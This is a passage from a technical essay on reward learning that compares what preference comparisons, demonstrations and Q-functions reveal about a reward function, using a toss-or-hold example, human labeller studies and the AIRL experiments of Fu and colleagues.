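where G is the return of the clip, so that mistakes are more common when the returns are close. Take two clips of one transition each, in which the agent tosses in the same state and reaches A in one and C in the other. With β = 1, the labeller prefers the toss to A with probability 0.98 under R₁, because the returns differ by 4, and with probability 0.5 under R₂. A handful of comparisons will usually settle which reward it is.

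With unlimited comparisons of fragments of any length, the learner can recover the reward of every possible transition exactly. The proof in Skalse and colleagues compares a single transition with an empty fragment, in which nothing has happened yet and the return is 0. The reward then follows from the choice probability P:

R(s,a,s') = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P))

For instance, a labeller with β = 1 who prefers a toss to A over nothing 88% of the time must value it at +2. This proof relies on an odd question, since it isn't obvious how to show a person an empty clip. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes no comparison. The constant is harmless in a process that never ends, where it amounts to potential shaping with a constant potential, but it can change which policy is best in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal. *Models of human preference for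 learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 per step. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between clips of equal length still reveal the split between A and C, because the constant cancels.

Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories from the initial states are slightly less informative than exact returns, because they reveal the difference between two returns but not either return itself. The potential can therefore take any constant value k on the initial states, instead of zero. The split is again visible, because the trajectories with returns 11 and 7 differ by 4, just as the single transitions do.

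One can also ask a labeller to choose between lotteries, for example between one trajectory for certain and a 50% chance of each of two others. If the labeller maximises expected return and makes no mistakes, unlimited choices of this kind determine the reward up to shaping with a potential that is the same at every initial state, multiplication by a positive number, and changes to unreachable transitions. Skalse and colleagues derive this from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that such choices determine a utility function up to its zero point and unit.

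In the example, suppose the labeller chooses between a trajectory that holds forever and a lottery that gives "toss to A, then hold" with probability p and "toss to C, then hold" otherwise. Under R₁, the lottery is worth 11p + 7(1 − p), which equals the value of holding, 10, at p = 3/4. The labeller therefore prefers the lottery when p is above 3/4 and holding when p is below it. Under R₂, the lottery is worth 9 for every p, so the labeller always prefers to hold.

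This works only because the experimenter can choose p. If the experimenter offers only lotteries that a policy can produce in the actual environment, the coin is always fair, and R₁ and R₂ give every such lottery the same expected return. Asking people to compare whole policies by their expected results would therefore not reveal the split, and neither do demonstrations.

### Why error-free rankings contain less

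In this model, a labeller who sometimes makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are, while an error-free ranking shows only which is larger.

In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk and get either a prize or −10, each with probability 1/2. The process ends after this one choice. An error-free labeller ranks the three outcomes as win, safe, lose, whether the prize is 11 or 9. But the risk is worth +0.5 on average with a prize of 11 and −0.5 with a prize of 9, so the ranking does not show whether the agent should take it.

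Longer clips sometimes help, because their returns are sums. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1.9, with γ = 0.9. A clip with a single reward of 1.9 ties with a clip of two rewards of 1, since 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues use such a process to show that an error-free ranking of fragments can sometimes determine the reward up to a positive factor. In another process, the agent receives a positive reward on its first step and nothing after that, so any positive number would give the same ranking. They conclude that error-free comparisons are not always sufficient to find an optimal policy, while noisy ones are.

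The advantage of noise depends on the strong assumptions that the learner has unlimited data and knows exactly how mistakes depend on the returns. If a labeller picks the wrong clip 5% of the time however far apart the two clips' returns are, the mistakes contain no information about the size of the gap.

Even when the model is right, telling two rewards apart can take too much data. A labeller with β = 1 who compares winning with playing safe makes about one mistake in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and one in 8,000 if it is 9. No realistic dataset would separate the two prizes. A much noisier labeller with β = 0.1 prefers the win 75% of the time if the prize is 11 and 71% if it is 9, and about a thousand comparisons would be enough to detect that difference. So the theoretical result is most useful when the labeller is quite unsure, and has almost no practical use when the differences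 in reward are large.

### Do labellers judge outcomes or decisions?

All of this assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it. Suppose a friend spends her savings on lottery tickets and wins. Some people would say she did well because she is rich now, and others would say she made a stupid choice and got lucky. The usual model, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return model, assumes that people judge as the first group does.

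They propose an alternative based on regret. The regret of a transition is V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s,a), the expected return the agent gives up by choosing a instead of an optimal action. The regret of a clip is the sum over its transitions, and the labeller tends to prefer the clip with less regret, again with more mistakes when the two are close. In the gamble with a prize of 11, this labeller ranks winning and losing equally and prefers both to playing safe, because taking the risk was the right decision. With a prize of 9, the labeller prefers playing safe. The preferences of an error-free regret labeller therefore reveal the best action, unlike those of an error-free partial-return labeller.

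The relation to redistribution becomes clear if we split the value of a transition into two parts:

R(s,a,s') + γV⋆(s') − V⋆(s) = [Q⋆(s,a) − V⋆(s)] + [R(s,a,s') + γV⋆(s') − Q⋆(s,a)]

The first bracket is the quality of the decision, which equals minus the regret. The second bracket is luck, which averages zero over successor states. In the example under R₁, a toss scores −1 for the decision, and its luck term is +2 if it leads to A and −2 if it leads to C. Redistribution leaves Q⋆ and V⋆ unchanged, so it changes only the luck term, and someone who ignores luck cannot reveal the redistribution.

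Regret labels leave the same ambiguity in the reward as noisy demonstrations. Since the smallest possible regret is zero, unlimited noisy comparisons determine the regret of every action and therefore the optimal advantage function, which fixes the reward up to redistribution and shaping. For two actions in the same state, the regret labeller has the same choice probabilities as a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. With β = 1, the labeller prefers a clip of holding to a clip of tossing 73% of the time.

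Knox and colleagues prove that their regret model is "identifiable" and that the partial return model isn't always. They use the word for recovering the set of optimal policies, not the reward itself. Redistribution and shaping leave that set unchanged, so the result is consistent with the loss of information I just described.

There is also a model in between. The left-hand side of the equation above counts decision and luck together, and also counts where the agent ends up. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call it the change in expected return. It is simply the reward R after potential shaping with Φ = V⋆. Labels of this kind therefore hide all potential shaping but reveal redistribution, which is the reverse of what a Q-function does. The three models predict the following choices for β = 1 and clips of one transition:

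| What the labeller compares | Toss to A over toss to C, under R₁ | Same, under R₂ | Hold over toss to A, under R₁ | Same, under R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Change in expected return | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Regret | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The first two rows agree only because all three states have the same value in this example. They differ when a clip ends in a particularly good or bad state. Knox and colleagues imagine two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash would come after the clip ends.

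### What people actually do

Knox and colleagues tested their model with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared routes of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50, running into a sheep gave a penalty of 50, and smaller rewards and penalties depended on the road surface, coins and roadblocks. Regret predicted the labels better than partial return, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. But every move in this task had a certain result, so regret was the same as the negative change in expected return. The experiment therefore shows that people consider where a route leads, but it can't show whether they make allowance for bad luck when they judge one.

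Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later began with a similar grid, taught people the rewards, and then tried to influence which model their labels followed. In a group of ten people without special instructions, an error-free regret model matched 69% of the labels and partial return matched 54%. In another group of ten, who learned to compute partial return and use it for their choices, partial return matched 75.5%. Changing only the question also raised the match with partial return, from 55% of labels for the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to 65% when people had to say which path had "better immediate outcomes".

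These groups are small, but the effect of training is large. This suggests that task designers can partly determine whether labels depend on outcomes or decisions. However, participants trained to use regret agreed with their rule more than those trained to use partial return, with average ratings of 6.3 and 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran only one experiment that involved chance. They added tunnels to the grid, and each tunnel took the vehicle to another tunnel at random. Entering one was a good idea far from the destination but a bad idea close to it. One group of ten answered the neutral question, another said which path reflected "better decision-making", and a third said which path they would "prefer to start with". The second question was meant to encourage people to judge paths by regret, and the third to judge them by change in expected return, including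 luck.

Neither question moved labels significantly towards its intended model, though the question about which path to start with moved them significantly towards regret. I would not read much into this shift, since it was an unplanned result among several tests with ten people per group. The experiment also had no condition for partial return, and it measured how well each model fitted the labels as a whole, not how people compare a lucky and an unlucky result of the same action.

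R₁ would allow a more direct test. We could teach people its payouts, tell them that the coin is fair, and ask them to compare a toss that reached A with a toss that reached C. A near-constant preference for A would show that they judge outcomes, and indifference would show that they judge decisions. I suspect most people would fall somewhere in between. If a labeller counts luck at half its weight, then with β = 1 she prefers the toss to A with probability 0.88 instead of 0.98. A learner that assumes she judges outcomes will infer payouts of +1 and −1 instead of +2 and −2, because her labels would be the same if she judged only outcomes but cared half as much about the coin.

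### When the learner has the wrong model of the labeller

Nearly all work on learning from comparisons has assumed that the labels follow partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if they follow regret instead. The learner then mistakes the optimal advantage function for the reward. In our example, it would assign a reward of 0 to holding and −1 to tossing, wherever the coin lands. These rewards differ from R₁, but they are a redistribution of a shaped version of it, so they lead to the same optimal policy as long as the coin stays fair.

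The opposite mistake, assuming regret when the labeller judges outcomes, can be worse. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and −100 otherwise, the alternative is a safe 0, and both lead to equally good states. Such a labeller with β = 1 prefers the safe clip 27% of the time when the gamble won and practically always when it lost. If winning and losing clips appear as often as those outcomes occur, the labeller prefers the safe clip about 34% of the time overall. A learner that assumes regret has to explain all these labels by a single judgement about the decision, so it will conclude that gambling is better, even though the gamble loses 9.1 on average.

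Judging regret is also demanding, because the labeller must know what the best alternative to an action would have led to. For this reason *SP3O*, a 2026 paper on learning directly from comparisons of clips, proposes a model between partial return and regret. It includes a version of the Q-function in the labeller's judgement, and assumes only that she understands the dynamics that arise under the policy she is evaluating. This is less demanding, but the labels still may not reveal how reward is split between successor states. Redistribution stays hidden whenever labels depend on the reward only through Q-values, whatever policy the Q-values belong to.

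Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of label. Outcome labels show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and decision labels show that buying the ticket is a mistake. In the gamble with an unknown prize, error-free outcome labels rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, while error-free decision labels show whether the prize is above or below 10. A learner with both can infer what the agent should do and which outcomes are better.

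## What stays ambiguous when the reward may depend only on states, or on states and actions

A state-action reward has only one number for each pair (s,a), so reward cannot be redistributed between successor states. This seems to make the learner's task much easier, because redistribution accounts for 12 of the 15 dimensions of the reward that cannot be determined from a noisy policy in the toss-or-hold example. Potential shaping accounts for the other three, and all three remain, even though the shaping term γΦ(s') depends on the successor state.

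### One reward for every value function

Cao and colleagues prove this for a soft-optimal demonstrator. Suppose an observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor, the entropy weight α (which they write as λ) and the demonstrator's policy π. The observer can then choose any function v of the state, and exactly one state-action reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function:

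r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S')|s,a]

The proof takes four steps.

1. A soft-optimal demonstrator picks a with probability exp((Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))/α), so α log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s).
2. Replacing Q_soft(s,a) by r(s,a) + γE[V_soft(S')|s,a] and solving for r gives the formula, with v = V_soft. No other reward can have this policy and this value function.
3. In the other direction, take any v and define r by the formula. Then r(s,a) + γE[v(S')|s,a] = α log π(a|s) + v(s).
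4. The soft value of these numbers is α log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)/α) = v(s), because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the soft value function of r, and step 1 gives back the policy π.

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the same argument works if (1/β) log(π(a|s)/max_b π(b|s)) replaces α log π(a|s).

Take the demonstrator who holds 73% of the time in every state, with α = 1. Here are three choices of v and the rewards that go with them:

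| Chosen v | Hold, in A or C | Toss, in A or C | Hold, in B | Toss, in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | −0.31 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| 13.13 everywhere | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 23.13 in B, 13.13 elsewhere | −8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The second row is the average of R₁ and R₂, and the third is the earlier reward that pays 8 more for tossing than for holding. In the first row, the future is worth the same whatever the agent does, so the policy depends only on the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues note that a popular family of maximum-entropy methods in effect makes this choice, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator does not look ahead.

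A student who revises every evening may enjoy the subject, or she may hate it but want to pass the exam. Her revising doesn't show how much of her motivation is immediate and how much lies in the future, and v is the observer's guess about the future part.

If two choices v and v' give the rewards r and r', the formula implies

r'(s,a) − r(s,a) = γE[Φ(S')|s,a] − Φ(s), with Φ = v − v'

This is averaged shaping, which is potential shaping with the next state's potential replaced by its expected value. With n states and m actions, the ambiguity therefore has n dimensions, one for the value of v at each state. The reward has nm numbers, and the policy determines n(m − 1) of them. The policy leaves three of six numbers undetermined in the toss-or-hold example, and 100 of 400 in a process with 100 states and 4 actions.

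Cao and colleagues also ran a numerical test with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards and dynamics. They gave a fitting procedure the exact policy and transition probabilities, and started it from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the demonstrator's action probabilities with errors on the order of 0.0001, but they were not the true rewards. More data could not have helped, since the procedure already had the exact policy.

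The result depends on a demonstrator who gives every action positive probability and chooses without constraints. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows what happens otherwise, using a process with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2. With α = 1, a soft-optimal agent picks the better action 88% of the time, and an observer can infer the difference of 2 from this frequency. If a safety rule caps the better action at 75%, the agent picks it exactly 75% of the time for any difference above about 1.1, so the observer learns only a lower bound. The same happens without the cap if a penalty on the squared probabilities replaces the entropy bonus. The agent then always picks the better action, and any difference of at least 1 would produce the same behaviour.

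### Shaping that leaves the domain and comes back

In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues discuss what their results for transition rewards imply when the reward may depend only on states, or on states and actions. They say that redistribution is no longer possible. Potential shaping is restricted in most processes, because the shaped reward may depend on the successor state, but they say some shaping usually remains. For example, a constant potential k adds (γ − 1)k to every reward, whatever the successor state. They conclude that a Q-function now determines the reward completely, and that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's policy leaves the same ambiguity as noisy comparisons of trajectories.

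The claim about Q-functions is correct because r(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − γE[V^π(S')], and an observer can compute the right-hand side. If the reward depends only on the state, even the value function of a known policy determines it, since r(s) = V^π(s) − γE[V^π(S')], where the next state S' depends on the action the policy chooses.

The claim about comparisons fails in the toss-or-hold example. Start with a reward of zero everywhere and choose the potential Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = Φ(C) = 0. The averaged shaping term is 0.9 × 1/2 − Φ(s) = 0.45 − Φ(s) for a toss and −Φ(s) for holding:

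| | In A | In B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward for a toss that reaches A | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Shaped reward for a toss that reaches C | −1 | 0 |
| Average for a toss | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| Reward for holding | −1 | 0 |

The last two rows form a state-action reward. In every state, the reward is 0.45 higher for tossing than for holding, but a toss has an even chance of leading to A, where the next reward is 1 lower whichever action the agent takes. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, which cancels the gain. Both actions therefore have the same Q⋆, and a noisy demonstrator picks each half the time, as she would with a reward of zero.

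A labeller who compares trajectories can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose the agent starts in B, tosses once and then holds forever. The return is 0.45 if the toss leads to C and 0.45 − 0.9 = −0.45 if it leads to A. A labeller with β = 1 prefers the trajectory that reaches C 71% of the time, but would be indifferent if the reward were zero. So comparisons are more informative than demonstrations here, even though the reward depends only on the state and the action.

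The mistake comes from restricting the two kinds of change separately. Shaping the zero reward produces the first two rows of the table, which depend on where the coin lands and so fall outside the smaller domain. Averaging the two rows is a redistribution, and it brings the reward back inside. Skalse and Abate describe this subtlety in their later paper: on state-action rewards, the only redistribution is to change nothing, and the only shaping is by a constant, yet the two together allow averaged shaping with any potential. (They require the reward to ignore the successor state even for impossible transitions. If only possible transitions count, potentials with Φ(A) = Φ(C) also stay inside the domain in our example, which leaves one dimension of three that needs the detour.)

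The bonus of 0.45 for tossing balances the loss at A only if the coin is fair.

### When every action has a certain result

In a deterministic process, each state-action pair has a single successor s', so E[Φ(S')|s,a] is Φ(s'), and every potential-shaped reward can be written as a function of state and action without averaging over successors. Suppose we replace the toss with two separate actions, one that leads to A and one that leads to C. With the same potential as before, going to A earns an extra 0.9 − Φ(s), while going to C or B earns an extra −Φ(s). As always with potential shaping, the differences in return between trajectories from the same starting state stay the same, and so does their order.

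The claim about comparisons therefore holds for a deterministic process with a single initial state from which the agent can reach every other state. In that case, neither demonstrations nor comparisons reveal any of the n dimensions of shaping. With two initial states, comparisons again reveal more than demonstrations, because a labeller can compare trajectories that start in different states, while demonstrations never show which starting state the agent would prefer.

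### What a deadline adds

An observer can learn a lot about why the student opened her books before the exam from whether she opens them on the evening after it. Cao and colleagues also study this kind of case, in which the demonstrator has a fixed number of steps, the reward function stays the same throughout, and the observer knows the reward for the final state. They build on work by Kim and colleagues on deterministic processes.

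On the last step, the demonstrator's choices depend only on the immediate rewards and the known final reward. Suppose the final reward is zero. With the strange reward that pays 8 more for tossing, a soft-optimal agent with α = 1 tosses more than 99.9% of the time on its last step. With a reward of 1 for holding and 0 for tossing, it holds 73% of the time. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour when there is no deadline, but to different behaviour on the last step when there is one. In terms of shaping, the remainder γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer shrinks to zero, so it affects the agent's choices.

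The last step fixes the differences between actions within each state, but the observer also needs to compare the states. Each sequence of actions gives a list of the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state. Cao and colleagues show that if n of these lists are linearly independent and every state is accessible by the last step, the observer can determine the reward up to a constant. In a deterministic process where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach any other within d steps, d + 1 steps are enough.

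The toss-or-hold example fails this test. After the start, the agent spends the same expected time in A as in C, whatever it does. The deadline reduces the hidden dimensions from three to two. One is the constant, and the other is raising both rewards in A and lowering both in C by the same amount.

### Does any state-only reward fit?

A reward that ignores the action has to satisfy a further condition. In the formula for r(s,a), the right-hand side must be the same for all actions in a state. Pick any action a₀ as a reference. Subtracting the formula for a₀ from the formula for a and dividing by α gives

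log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = (γ/α)(E[v(S')|s,a] − E[v(S')|s,a₀]), for every s and a

A state-only reward explains the policy exactly when some v solves all these equations, and the formula then gives one. Cao and colleagues prove this test and note that it is demanding. There are n(m − 1) equations that are not trivially true, but v has only n − 1 free values, because adding a constant to v does not change the right-hand side.

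In the toss-or-hold example with α = 1, the three equations are

log(π(hold|s)/π(toss|s)) = 0.9 × (v(B) − (v(A) + v(C))/2), for s = A, B, C

The right-hand side doesn't depend on s, so a reward on states alone can explain a demonstrator only if she holds with the same probability in all three states. The demonstrator who holds 73% of the time meets this condition, and a reward of 1.11 for being in B and 0 elsewhere explains her behaviour. No reward on states alone can explain a demonstrator who holds 73% of the time in A and 60% in B and C.

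Policies estimated from data will almost never satisfy the equations exactly. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares and examining the resulting reward. For the demonstrator who failed, the three log ratios are 1.00, 0.41 and 0.41, and the best v fits their average, 0.60. The remaining reward still depends on the action, since the reward for holding is 0.40 higher than for tossing in A and 0.20 lower in B and C. An observer can then judge whether such differences could be sampling error.

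### A reward at A or a reward at C

If a state-only reward fits, we can check whether it is the only one by supposing that v and v + u both pass the test.

1. Subtracting one set of equations from the other gives E[u(S')|s,a] = E[u(S')|s,a₀] for every s and a. No action can change the expected value of u.
2. Form a matrix D whose rows are the differences τ(s,a) − τ(s,a₀), with one column for each state. The condition is then Du = 0. Constant functions u always satisfy it, because each row adds up to zero.
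3. If D has rank n − 1, constants are the only solutions. Then v is unique up to a constant, and so is the reward.
4. If the rank is lower, there is a solution u that is not constant, and it changes the reward by u(s) − γE[u(S')|s,a₀]. Where u is largest, this change is at least (1 − γ) times the maximum of u, and where u is smallest, it is at most (1 − γ) times the minimum. So the change isn't constant either, and the data leave a real ambiguity.

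Cao and colleagues state this condition in terms of the functions u that satisfy the equations for all actions at once. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the rank version, which is easier to check on a computer. They find that the same rank determines whether two demonstrators with different discount factors reveal a state-action reward. In a deterministic process, the condition reduces to decomposability, which depends on which states the agent can reach from a common predecessor.

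In the toss-or-hold example, all three rows of D are (1/2, −1, 1/2). The rank is 1, and it would have to be 2. A policy therefore reveals only one number about a state-only reward:

(r(A) + r(C))/2 − r(B)

This number is 1/2 whether the reward is 1 at A alone, 1 at C alone, or 100 at A and −99 at C. With α = 1, the demonstrator tosses 61% of the time in each case, because the toss is worth 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 more than holding. She may like A and not care about C, or the other way round, or she may only dislike B.

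Up to shaping, R₁ is the state-only reward with 2.22 in A, 1.11 in B and −2.22 in C, and R₂ is the one with 0 in A, 1.11 in B and 0 in C. Redistribution itself is impossible in this domain, but the gamble it hid before is still hidden, because a state-only reward can attach the payouts to the states that the coin flip leads to.

The table counts the hidden numbers in the toss-or-hold example, leaving out impossible transitions and assuming that the agent can start in any state:

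| Reward may depend on | Numbers in the reward | Hidden by a Q-function | Hidden by a noisy policy | Hidden by noisy comparisons of whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, action and successor state | 9 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| State and action | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| State | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A third action can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the demonstrator can also walk to A with certainty. This adds the row (1, −1, 0) to D and raises the rank to 2. With a reward of 1 at A, she walks 49% of the time, tosses 31% and holds 20%. With a reward of 1 at C, she walks 28% of the time, tosses 44% and holds 28%. Two actions can also be enough if their effects vary between states, for example if the coin is biased towards A in one state and fair in the others.

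Prior knowledge about the reward also reduces the ambiguity. If the observer knows that B and C have reward 0, the visible number is r(A)/2, so the observer can work out r(A) exactly, not just up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a rank test for restrictions of this kind, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

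Some ambiguities remain no matter what actions the agent can take. If the state includes today's weather, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, then no action changes the expected value of any function of the weather. Someone who loves sunshine can't choose the weather, so her choices may not reveal this preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, the reward stays ambiguous however many demonstrators are observed in different environments.

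They also warn against trusting a rank calculated from estimated transition probabilities. Suppose the true coin is fair everywhere, but in a finite sample it reaches A 49% of the time from A and 51% of the time from B. The estimated matrix has rank 2, so the observer would conclude that the reward is identifiable. Solving the equations then gives

v(A) − v(C) = (log ratio of toss to hold in B − the same log ratio in A) / 0.018

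An error of 0.1 in the estimated log ratios changes the answer by more than 5. Cao and colleagues therefore advise checking how strongly the equations amplify small errors (their conditioning), as well as whether they have a unique solution.

### What a state-only reward cannot express

If two actions in a state have the same distribution over successor states, the right-hand side of the existence test is zero. A state-only reward then cannot express a preference between them, and can fit the demonstrator's behaviour only if she picks them equally often. For example, someone might take the lift to the fourth floor nine days out of ten and the stairs on the tenth. A reward for being on the fourth floor explains why she goes there but predicts that she uses the stairs half the time. Adding her tiredness to the state would let a state-only reward express her preference for the lift, since the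 stairs would then lead to a different state.

The restriction is wider than this. Suppose a heater controls a room whose temperature in an hour is the current temperature plus the heating plus random noise. If the heater's reward depends only on the temperature, it should aim for the same temperature whatever the current one is. With a target of 20 degrees, it should add 5 degrees on average when the room is at 15, and 2 degrees when the room is at 18. If it closes only half the gap, no reward on temperature alone can explain its behaviour, and the reward must also penalise the heating itself. This is a special case of a result by Cao and colleagues for linear dynamics with normally distributed noise and quadratic rewards. In that setting, a state-only reward can explain a policy only if the slope of the average action, as a function of the state, takes one particular value, and the reward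 is then unique up to a constant.

State-action rewards have no such limits. For any set of actions chosen in each state, a reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for all others makes exactly the chosen actions optimal, whatever the dynamics. An agent that takes only chosen actions gets a return of 0, while any other action gives an immediate −1 that later rewards can't offset, since none are positive. In the toss-or-hold example, there are eight ways to assign one action to each state, and a state-action reward can make any of them the only optimal policy. A state-only reward can do this for just two of them, always tossing and always holding, because the difference in value between the two actions is the same in every state.

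For noisy policies, choosing v = 0 gives the reward α log π(a|s), which explains any policy that uses every action. A single policy in a single environment therefore can't refute the hypothesis that the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some state-action reward, but it can refute the same hypothesis for state-only rewards. Even if the policy fits a state-only reward, the demonstrator's actual reward may still depend on actions. For example, the policy of a demonstrator who enjoys holding for its own sake, equally in all three states, fits a state-only reward, although her reward depends on the action and not on being in B.

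## Learning a state-only reward from demonstrations

The formulas so far require a known policy and known transition probabilities. Someone who watches an expert steer a simulated robot knows neither, and has only recordings of the expert and the chance to practise in the same simulator. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a well-known method for this situation. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because rewards learned with earlier methods often stopped working when the environment changed. To address this, they made the learned reward depend only on the state.

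### A classifier with a reward inside it

AIRL trains a policy that imitates the demonstrator and a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell the demonstrator's actions from the policy's. In the simplest version, the discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator as

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability with which the current policy picks the action, which the learner knows, and f is the function that training adjusts. Each round has four steps:

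1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f so that D is high on the demonstrator's data and low on the policy's data.
3. Give the policy a reward of log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) for each action.
4. Improve the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The reward in step 3 simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own choices is their entropy, so the policy maximises the return from f plus an entropy bonus with α = 1. This makes it the soft-optimal policy for the reward f.

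If training succeeds, the policy ends up matching the demonstrator, and the discriminator can only guess. D is then 1/2 everywhere, which means that exp(f(s,a)) = π(a|s), or

f(s,a) = log π(a|s)

For a soft-optimal demonstrator with α = 1, this is the advantage Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s). If she holds 73% of the time in the toss-or-hold example, f is log 0.73 = −0.31 for holding and log 0.27 = −1.31 for tossing. These are the rewards we got earlier by setting v = 0.

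The advantage works as a reward in the original environment. But if a commuter turns left at a junction because the station is on the left, the advantage rewards turning left, and it still does after the station moves to the right. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Their solution is to show the discriminator the next state as well, and to build f from two functions of the state:

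f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The learned reward is g, and the other two terms are potential shaping with potential h. After training, the learner keeps g and throws h away. (In the state-action version of AIRL, g may depend on the action too.)

Since log π(a|s) depends on the action and g(s) does not, f can distinguish between actions only through h(s'), which depends on the state they lead to. This is correct in a deterministic process with a state-only reward r, because the advantage r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), where V is the soft value function, has the same form as f, with r in place of g and V in place of h.

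An example with three actions in place of the coin shows how this recovers a reward. The actions lead to A, B and C with certainty, and the true reward is 1 in A and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the demonstrator goes to A 55% of the time and to B and C 22% each.

1. The log ratio of going to A and going to B is 0.9. It must equal γ(h(A) − h(B)), so h is 1 higher in A than in B. The same holds for A and C.
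2. The demonstrator behaves the same way in every state, so g(s) − h(s) must be the same in every state.
3. Therefore g is also 1 higher in A than in B and C, which is the true reward up to a constant.

The general proof requires the dynamics to be decomposable, meaning that all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. A chess piece that must move one square up, down, left or right violates this condition, because every move changes the colour of the square, so no square leads to both a black and a white one. One could then raise h on all black squares and adjust g to compensate. The condition would hold if the piece could also stay where it is.

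Fu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained AIRL recovers the reward and the value function, each up to a constant, if the process is deterministic and decomposable and the true reward depends only on the state.

### The experiments of 2017

The first test used randomly generated MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered this reward up to a constant, while the state-action version learned a shaped reward.

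The other tests changed the environment after the reward had been learned. In the first, a point had to get around a wall in a small maze to reach a goal. The way around was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to run forwards, first with normal legs and then with its two front legs shrunk and disabled.

For each task, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in the original environment and trained a new policy on that reward in the changed one. This is hard because adversarial training tends to produce rewards that work only near the latest policy. To reduce this problem, they also trained the discriminator on data from the previous 20 rounds.

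The table gives mean scores over five runs in the changed environments. GAN-GCL is a related method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories. GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, learns no usable reward, so its policy was copied to the new environment.

| Method | Inputs of the learned reward | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
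| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL | None (copied policy) | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one, while the state-action reward led the point along its old route and into the wall. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations, but it scored only about 41% of what was possible with the true reward.

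The two versions of AIRL used the same training method, so the difference in their results is good evidence that leaving the action out of the reward helped in these tasks. GAN-GCL failed with either kind of reward, so leaving out the action was not enough by itself.

When Fu and colleagues used AIRL only to imitate an expert, without changing the environment, restricting the reward to states lowered the score on two of four tasks. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, compared with 1811.2 for the expert and −988.4 for a random policy. On the ordinary ant, the score fell from 1238.6 to 1089.3, and on Pendulum and Swimmer it hardly changed.

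### Why the guarantee fails when chance is involved

The proof that AIRL recovers the true reward assumes deterministic dynamics. Theorem 5.1 in the same paper does not need this assumption. According to the theorem, if the true reward is state-only and the dynamics are decomposable, any state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's policy also leads to the right behaviour under all other dynamics.

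1. If r and r' give the same policy, there is a function Φ with r'(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(S')|s,a] − Φ(s) for every s and a.
2. Neither reward depends on the action, so E[Φ(S')|s,a] must be the same for all actions in s.
3. Hence Φ has the same value at all successors of s.
4. Since all states are linked, Φ is constant, and r' differs from r only by a constant.

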